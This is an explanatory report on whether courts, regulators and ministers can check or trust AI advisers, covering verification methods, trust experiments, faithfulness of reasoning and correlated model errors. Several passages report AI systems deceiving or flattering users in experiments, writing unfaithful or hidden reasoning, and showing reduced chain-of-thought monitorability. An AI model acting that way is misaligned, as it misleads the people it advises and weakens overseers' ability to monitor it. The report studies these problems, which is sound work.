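*Frye*'s general-acceptance test relies on the judgment of the relevant expert community, which here would be people who have tested AI systems on this kind of claim. They could not judge the pattern in the medical records either, but they might agree on how often the system had been right about similar patterns that later research confirmed or refuted. This would require enough past claims with known answers, and some testers who do not work for the companies that sell the systems.

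Human experts also use AI advisers. If most toxicologists formed their opinions by consulting the same model, a court that asked what toxicologists believe would get the model's answer and mistake it for the judgment of a whole profession. To discover this, lawyers would have to ask the experts how they had reached their conclusions, and the jury would again have to judge experts' reasoning, the task Cheng wanted to spare it.

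## Acting only on what can be checked

A court could also set aside the AI system's claim about the solvent until the judge has a way to test it. Deferring to an adviser makes sense if someone has measured how often it is right, and only someone who can recognise a right answer can measure that. An institution that cannot tell good work from bad therefore cannot reliably commission good work. On this view, it should act only on claims that come with a check its own officials can run. The adviser's skill and honesty then matter much less, just as a bank clerk who counts the cash does not need to know whether the customer is honest.

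### Hiring an expert one cannot judge

John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, made this case in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because a client that ignorant would probably have hired someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems.

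Wentworth expects the same trouble when people ask AI systems how to make AI safe. In his example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Engineers look inside the model and find no sign of deception, so their boss decides to trust the answer. But the model was only predicting what text usually follows such a question on the internet. Developers now train their models to answer questions, so this example is dated, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler.

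Wentworth worries most that the client may never notice the failure. People can fix a bad process by trial and error only if they can see the errors. A cleverer or more honest AI system would not help a client who asks for the wrong thing, so he advises clients to learn the subject themselves. He thinks even partial knowledge would help.

In *Supervising unreliable experts*, yondonfu points out that managers get good work out of specialists who know more than they do. They have specialists review each other's work, ask colleagues to criticize a plan before anyone carries it out, and afterwards go over what went wrong. By watching, they also learn to recognize good questions. This is a fair reply to any claim that non-experts can never supervise experts. But companies also find out whether the bridge stands up and whether customers buy the product, so the reply is weakest where a failure would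 stay hidden, which is the case Wentworth cares about.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it, since otherwise someone who solved the problem could not convince anybody else. A recent result in computer science supports this. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that an AI model generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified them. They could check something that nobody in their field had managed to produce. But they are specialists, and a judge could not have checked it, so whether institutions can use this approach depends largely on how little expertise a check can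 require.

### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Some checks require hardly any expertise. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and with three billion users the number of groups has more than 2,200 digits. But if an AI adviser supplies 300 names, a clerk can look up all 44,850 pairs. Whether such problems are harder to solve than to check is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

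If the adviser reports instead that no such group exists, it has no list of names to hand over, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works in every case. Institutions often need to know that something does not exist, such as a flaw in an aircraft, a side effect of a drug or a hidden weapons factory.

Sampling is one way to check a long list of conditions. Suppose an AI adviser draws up a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and the schedule breaks one of them. An organiser who checks one requirement at random misses the fault with probability 0.99. If she does this 300 times, choosing from the full list each time, she misses it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%.

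She would have done better to check all 100 requirements once. Random checks save work only when a fault shows up in a large share of the requirements. If the schedule had broken ten requirements, 29 random checks would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all ten.

Mathematicians can sometimes arrange for a single fault to show up that often. Suppose an adviser claims to have multiplied two large square tables of numbers, A and B, and gives the answer C. In a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the checker picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *t*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *t*. If C is wrong anywhere, the two columns differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B directly takes about two billion additions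 and multiplications, while the five checks take about 30 million. The adviser cannot tailor a wrong answer to pass the checks, because it has to commit to C before it sees the random columns.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and ask when many small checks by a fallible person justify accepting an AI system's claim.

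In their procedure the claim stays fixed. The person chooses a check, the AI system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. One failure ends the review with a rejection. Each pass adds to a running score, which starts at 1 and which the person divides after every pass by

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* is the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. If she will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim when the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05). If she runs out of time first, she rejects it. Zhang and colleagues prove that her risk of accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, whatever the AI system says.

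For the schedule, *q* is 0.99. If the organiser carries out nine checks in ten correctly, she divides by 0.991 each time and needs 332 passes in a row, compared with 299 if she never slipped. But a sound schedule must also pass all 332 checks, and any slip might make it look faulty. Its chance of being accepted is guaranteed only to be at least the chance that she never slips, 0.9^332, which is practically zero. Every further check makes her less likely to accept a faulty schedule but more likely to reject a sound one. She could make slips rarer by looking twice before rejecting anything, but that would take more time.

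Freivalds's method does much better, because each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check a product of 20-by-20 tables, with targets of at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection. They assume that someone who multiplies the tables directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so she might accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time. For the same total effort, five of Freivalds's random checks would keep false acceptance below 3.3% and false rejection below 8.9%. Direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it took only half the effort they assume, and nobody has measured how much effort either task takes.

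The result also means that questioning an AI adviser freely, even at length, may add little to the guarantee, because the adviser's answers can steer the official towards the parts of a schedule that are in order. Zhang and colleagues therefore give credit only for the chance that a question was picked at random from a complete list, which the organiser must write before the conversation starts. If one question in five is random and the rest follow the conversation, she needs 1,663 passes.

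The simulations used only AI models, with one answering questions and another challenging the answers. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, it fooled Haiku in 6% to 9% of cases. But on 513 harder questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones.

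Haiku failed on the harder questions, as Wentworth would predict of a client facing questions beyond its ability. But the simulations do not test the theorem, because Haiku chose its own challenges and did not keep a running score. We do not yet know whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can leave the tedious work of checking a proof to a computer if they write the proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to test each step against fixed rules. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and supplied a Lean proof. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself,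 but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

Four weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows modestly with the size of the table, and the AI systems proved that the number needed for the permanent does not. Anthropic's proof takes up 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, and no human mathematician had checked it when it appeared (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Aaronson considers a Lean proof far stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally demand.

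The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows how quick such checking can be. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

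A day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles and proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Computers can check everything on that list except the first item, that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis.

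A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the author has declared both to be natural numbers, so a theorem about differences could be true only because of this convention. The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where specialists had examined the wording. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof.

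The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had no such ready-made statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider examined OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, although for a slightly slower method than the one in the paper. He also calculated that the paper's method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold. An official would need that calculation to judge whether the discovery threatened any real system, and could not get it from the Lean proof.

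A person can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls working through every step of a difficult proof as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing".

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether authors understand their papers. For the 2027 meeting, each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers write that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. They fear being flooded with papers, and talks by speakers who cannot answer basic questions. The two previous meetings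 received about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

A good talk doesn't make a theorem true, but the organisers also have to decide which results matter and which speakers other researchers can learn from, and the proof checker Lean can't help with either. *How Will We Judge?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that some theorists want university hiring committees to do something similar, by considering at most three of a candidate's recent papers and questioning the candidate closely about them, perhaps at a blackboard.

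### What courts, regulators and ministers could check

Few of the claims in this report have a formal statement, but parts of them can be checked. An expert on Camp Lejeune might rely on a study in which people exposed to a solvent developed kidney cancer *R* times as often as others. Under simple assumptions, the share of exposed patients whose cancer the solvent caused is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which is a third if *R* is 1.5 and a half if *R* is 2. A judge can check this arithmetic, confirm that the study reports the figure, and look up when the claimant lived on the base. But she cannot check whether the researchers measured exposure properly, whether a figure for factory workers also holds for families who drank the water, or whether the solvent caused this claimant's cancer.

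A safety assessment of an AI model includes test results, which a regulator with access to the model can reproduce, much as FDA statisticians rerun a drug company's analysis. If the model completes 3,000 random trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. At a million uses a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 failures daily. The figure also applies only to situations like those in the trials. The conference organiser had a complete list of requirements to draw from, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model could do harm. Engineers can prove in Lean that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "does no serious harm".

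An intelligence agency estimating a threat can check whether two reports come from the same person, or whether a satellite picture matches an informant's description. In Curveball's case, an agency with access to his employer's records could have learned that he had lost his job in 1995. But an agency cannot check what a foreign leader intends to do, and the leader may not have decided yet. It can score a forecast of an attack only afterwards, which is too late to help it decide how to respond to the threat.

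Refusing to act on testimony that can't be checked would mean rejecting many valid claims. Suppose that the water caused the illnesses of 400 of 1,000 Camp Lejeune claimants, and that an expert whose opinions nobody can check is right about 80% of the valid claims and 80% of the others. A court that follows the expert wrongly refuses 80 valid claims and pays 120 invalid ones. If it ignores him, it refuses all 400 valid claims, because claimants have to prove their case. Ignoring him is better only if a wrongful payment is at least about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The best argument for ignoring him is that the court doesn't know how accurate he is.

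The rule also favours whoever benefits from inaction. If victims have to prove harm, a polluter gains by never running the study that would make the harm checkable, whereas a drug company that has to prove safety has a reason to run the study. The case for refusing is therefore strongest when the party seeking permission could produce the evidence and a mistaken approval would be much worse than a delay. The release of a dangerous AI model might meet both conditions.

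An institution can also use advice it cannot check to decide where to look. If officials investigated only the benefit claims the 95%-accurate adviser flagged, they would find 95 of the 100 frauds with 590 investigations instead of 10,000. If those investigations were accurate, no honest claimant would lose a payment. But a minister who hears on Monday that an attack is coming on Tuesday may not have time to investigate, and if she waits for proof, she is in effect treating the warning as false.

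## Can non-experts tell a reliable adviser from a persuasive one?

Most ways of acting on expert testimony require someone to decide whether to believe an adviser without checking the claim themselves. A minister who has no time to investigate a warning has to judge whether its source is reliable. Cross-examination works only if jurors recognise a bad witness once a lawyer has exposed him. An officer who grades an informant has to notice when the informant is making things up, and someone who defers to an AI adviser has to recognise when she shouldn't.

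A non-expert might notice that a particular claim is wrong, or that a source is often wrong. The second is more useful, because it also helps her decide how much to trust the source on claims she can't judge at all.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, such as whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

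Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants adopted its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
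|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participant unsure of the fifth answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participant sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participant sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser with the better record. Without feedback, they relied no less on an adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row. That adviser's apparent lead in the table's last row could be due to chance. Those two groups had only 97 people in total, so the experiment also can't rule out a lead of about ten points for the helpful adviser.

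The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because the adviser's fifth answer in the third experiment was always wrong. Participants had started out with the right answer and 95% confidence in it, but two thirds of them switched to the wrong one because it came from the adviser that feedback had taught them to trust. Double agents exploit the same reliance on a track record when they pass on accurate reports for months before the false one that matters.

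People also did not always use what feedback had taught them. In the first experiment, those who had met the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its advice. The researchers estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance, since they were unsure of their own answers. But when a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can do the opposite of what it recommends.

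Participants could often tell that a particular claim was false. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it and got no feedback when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet on the fifth question the always-wrong adviser did as well as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Participants also couldn't tell whether an adviser with a bad record was mistaken or lying, and thought the two about equally likely.

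### Human advisers, flattery and the limits of the experiments

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant, and everyone got feedback. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, before any adviser had a track record, the rates were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans. GPT-5's rate did not clearly rise after that, even when it was always right. People seem to trust AI advisers highly at first and to trust them less when they learn of mistakes.

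By the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap may have been smaller because human advisers defended even correct answers badly. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

Human advisers were also worse than the AI at arguing for false answers. They succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. They did worst, at 26%, when they had to argue for a false answer that they had rejected themselves. A lawyer who cross-examines a human witness may benefit from this difficulty, which an AI adviser may not have.

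Across the four experiments, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with people who were already fairly sure of their own answers. The advantage was about one percentage point for someone 50% confident in her answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident. People seldom ask for advice when they are 90% confident, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least that much confidence were wrong.

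Flattery in the adviser's first message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading the participant, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Persuasion was also more likely when the adviser made misleading statements, and less likely when it appealed to authority. The study did not assign these tactics at random, so the adviser may partly have been flattering people who were about to agree anyway. Participants who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy thinking hard were a little harder.

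The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. They earned nothing for right answers, the questions were puzzles, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. A judge, by contrast, has weeks, lawyers on both sides and a strong reason to care. The adviser also lied on instruction, whereas ordinary AI errors are usually accidental and may be easier or harder to notice.

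### Learning without being told the answer

Earlier studies of human advisers were more encouraging. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to date historical events and gave them advisers' estimates. People learned which advisers were poor even without seeing the correct dates. Dating the American constitution to 1450 is an obvious error, but a choice between two answers leaves less room for errors like that. Jones and colleagues add that an adviser who can talk may explain such an error away.

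Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had volunteers judge which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots, and then hear a recorded adviser's opinion. Even volunteers who never learned the right answer came to favour the more accurate advisers. They seem to have used an adviser's agreement with them as a substitute for feedback, and to have given it more weight when they felt sure of their own answer.

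Some arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose you are right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and your errors are independent. You will agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If you are right 70% of the time, you will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Ranking the two by how often you agree with them puts them in the right order, although a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement. If you are right only half the time, you will agree with every adviser on half the questions, so you can't use agreement to tell which is more accurate. An intelligence analyst who knows her region may be right often enough to rank advisers this way, but a judge listening to toxicologists is probably much closer to 50%.

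Shared errors make agreement misleading. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and makes exactly your mistakes will agree with you on everything and seem perfect. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people's trust became distorted in this way when their errors and the adviser's were correlated. An AI adviser that learned from the same textbooks as an official, or that learned in training to please its users, could gain trust similarly.

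Jones and colleagues deliberately prevented participants from using agreement as a clue to an adviser's accuracy. Participants got two of the first four questions right, and every adviser, however accurate, agreed with them on exactly two. The experiments without feedback therefore tested whether people could judge an adviser by its arguments alone, and mostly they couldn't. In ordinary use, people could also consider how often an adviser agrees with them, which would help those who know the subject and mislead those who share the adviser's mistakes.

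### Do explanations help?

An explanation might partly replace feedback if it gives people something to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system was right about half of them. Participants could use its verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Some saw only the verdict and how certain the system was, while others also read an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen.

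Although the evidence was one click away, participants accepted the verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Neither kind of explanation made a clear difference to these rates. Participants said they had relied on the documents more often than on anything else. Of those who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations, so explanations seem to have replaced some reading. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants judged a document credible because it contained statistics.

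*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a much less encouraging figure from everyday use. Fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. An office that wants its staff to read the evidence should probably put it next to the advice.

Lack and colleagues focus mainly on chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many AI models generate before they answer. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinker, and that its reputation for superior intelligence then gives people a reason to let it think for them. They would discourage developers from having models give users any reasons. They do not test their argument with an experiment, and in the fact-checking study explanations did not make people accept more wrong verdicts. But other experiments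 suggest that people are poor at finding faults in such reasoning.

For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read an AI model's reasoning about a moral situation. In most cases the researchers had planted an error. Readers reported a problem in 69% of the texts that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those that left out a necessary step. They also reported a problem in 16% of the sound texts. Confident wording made readers less likely to find errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict.

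The low figure for omissions is a particular problem for institutions. A company that leaves out an unfavourable trial, or an analyst who doesn't mention that three reports come from one man, hasn't contradicted or invented anything, so readers can see the fault only if they know what should have been included.

People may not choose the most useful kind of explanation. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found planted errors more easily in a plain list of steps. With the formats they preferred, they wrongly flagged sound reasoning more often, and they often trusted the solutions without wanting to check them.

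An office could instead have an AI system check its human adviser in front of the client. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 157 people in a simulated session for choosing university courses. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it, even though the AI was always right. If clients treat corrections this way, a human adviser who can choose whether to run the check has a reason to skip it.

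### Whether an explanation shows how the answer came about

An AI adviser's explanation can be an argument for its conclusion or a report of how it reached that conclusion. If the adviser cites a study that found twice the usual rate of kidney cancer among people exposed to a solvent, a judge can look up the study, and it doesn't matter how the adviser reached its conclusion. If the adviser says it gave no weight to the claimant's sex, the judge has to trust its account of its own workings. Researchers call such an account faithful if it matches what the adviser did.

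*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then produce a justification. It may need the extra computation it does while generating the text, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers can test for the first by slipping a hint into the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, for the second by altering a step and checking whether the answer changes, and for the third by rewording the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse.

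Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the first kind in two large models. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy factual questions, the probe could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the model at that point removed up to 80% of the text with little loss of accuracy. On hard science questions it removed up to 30%, so more of that reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. When a model wrote that it had changed its mind, the probe's predictions usually shifted sharply too.

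A more practical test is whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other AI models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. If *A* is their accuracy without it and *B* their accuracy with it, the gain is

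(*B* − *A*)/(1 − *A*).

The gain, meaning the share of an observer's errors that the explanations eliminated, ranged from 11% to 37%. With a gain of 30%, an observer who was right 70% of the time would be right 79% of the time. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations another model wrote for it, even when the other model was stronger, so they seem to contain some real information about how the model decides.

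But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. An official who read only the first explanation would have concluded that sex played no part in the decision.

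Faithfulness also varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young, which found that faithfulness ranged from 40% to 90% across 12 models and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size.

It may be harder to tell how newer models reach their answers. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It can do many more tasks without any written reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes when it does reason in text. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models, and that none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Users often see only a summary of the reasoning. A court that admitted a model's stated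 reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer would be assuming that the record is accurate, which nobody has established.

### How soon institutions find out

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback came within minutes and was always correct. They point out that elsewhere it may arrive late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come.

Courts are the worst placed to tell a reliable expert from a persuasive one. A juror usually hears only one case. If a DNA test shows years later that a forensic examiner was wrong, the jurors who believed him will probably never judge another examiner. A judge may see the same toxicologist in several trials, but she learns only how often other judges and juries accepted his opinion.

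Regulators do get feedback, but it is slow, as it was with Ketek, and one-sided, because it comes only from the drugs they approve.

One-sided feedback can also make a worse adviser look better. Suppose 100 benefit claims are fraudulent, and officials investigate only the claims that an AI adviser flags. One adviser flags 590 claims, including 95 of the frauds, so about one in six of its accusations is right. Another flags 100 claims, 50 of them fraudulent, so half of its accusations are right. The officials would trust the second adviser more, and would never learn that it had missed half the frauds.

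Intelligence agencies can judge reliability better than courts when their analysts make forecasts that can be checked by a set date, as the Canadian analysts did, but someone still has to record how many were right. The agencies may do no better than a court on claims like Curveball's, about what a hostile government already has.

### What would settle the question for professionals

A convincing experiment would use people who make such decisions for a living and old cases whose outcomes the researchers know. Benefit officers could work through closed claims, drug reviewers through old applications, and analysts through questions from past years. Each would get an AI adviser that was right, say, 95% or 75% of the time and made its own natural mistakes. An adviser trained on the old cases would spoil the test.

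The participants would work with the adviser for months. Some would learn the outcome of each case immediately, some after half a year, some only for the claims or drugs they approved, and some never. Some in each group would also get explanations or the underlying documents. The researchers would compare how often people followed the adviser when it was right and when it was wrong. Ratings alone would not be enough, because the students who rated an adviser unreliable often followed it anyway.

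The experiment would need about 380 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that between 48% and 38%, counting one decision per person. It could use fewer people if each decided many cases. If professionals who got no feedback still followed the better adviser more, an agency could leave more to their judgement; otherwise it would have to supply the feedback itself.

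The design depends on old cases with known outcomes, and there are hardly any for claims like those at Camp Lejeune. Researchers could instead use toxicology questions that later studies have settled, but they would have to assume that someone who can spot a bad adviser on those questions can also spot one on what caused a particular man's cancer.

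## Does agreement between AI advisers count as corroboration?

An official who cannot tell whether an AI adviser is reliable might check whether a second one agrees, but this helps only if the second one's errors are at least partly independent of the first one's. Patients do this with doctors, and Cheng would have juries do it on a larger scale by following the scientific consensus. Powell had three other sources who seemed to support Curveball, but their support turned out to be worth very little.

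### What a second adviser adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence beyond his own word, although each of them is as reliable as he is.

Suppose one adviser has endorsed a claim. Let *t* be the probability that a second adviser also endorses it if the claim is true, and *f* the probability that it does so if the claim is false. The second endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *t*/*f*. A guru's follower endorses whatever the guru endorses, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change.

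Suppose a claim about a solvent is as likely to be true as false, and an adviser that is right 80% of the time endorses it. The odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 1. If a second adviser is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it has an 80% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so its agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, those chances might be 90% and 60%, and its agreement raises the probability only from 80% to 86%. Even when a second adviser often disagrees with the first, its agreement adds nothing if it is equally likely, say 40%, whether the claim is true or false.

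Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to be partly independent of the first. She can bypass his testimony, for instance by running her own experiment. Or she can listen to his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only once she has answered them. Goldman thought a novice could often presume some independence among scientists, because they criticise one another. AI advisers don't all follow one leader, but they learned from much of the same text, so two of them can make the same mistake without either getting it from the other.

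### The effective number of advisers

If *n* advisers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. Ten advisers with *r* = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or 1.8. Hiring more would hardly help, since the figure can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

The formula comes from the statistics of averages, where shared errors do not cancel out. It assumes that the advisers are about equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. It describes how precise an average is, not how often a majority vote is right, so a panel of weak advisers can have a high effective number and still do worse than one good adviser. An average correlation can also hide a small group of advisers that fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates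 Evidence*, found that when errors are concentrated in such a group, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

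Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, but the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an office that bought both would in effect have had one opinion.

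Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly AI judges' errors correlate when they pick the better of two answers. Their main panel consisted of five small models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. They also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. That estimate is rough because each model made only about 30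 mistakes on the 400 questions, but even at the low end of the correlation's range (0.42), the three would be equivalent to only 1.6.

The correlation for forecasts looks higher still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those rates, three AI forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three human forecasters to about 2 to 2.5. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both miss by 70 points even though neither made a mistake. This affects the human figures too, but they come from different questions, so the comparison is rough.

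### AI judges and models like themselves

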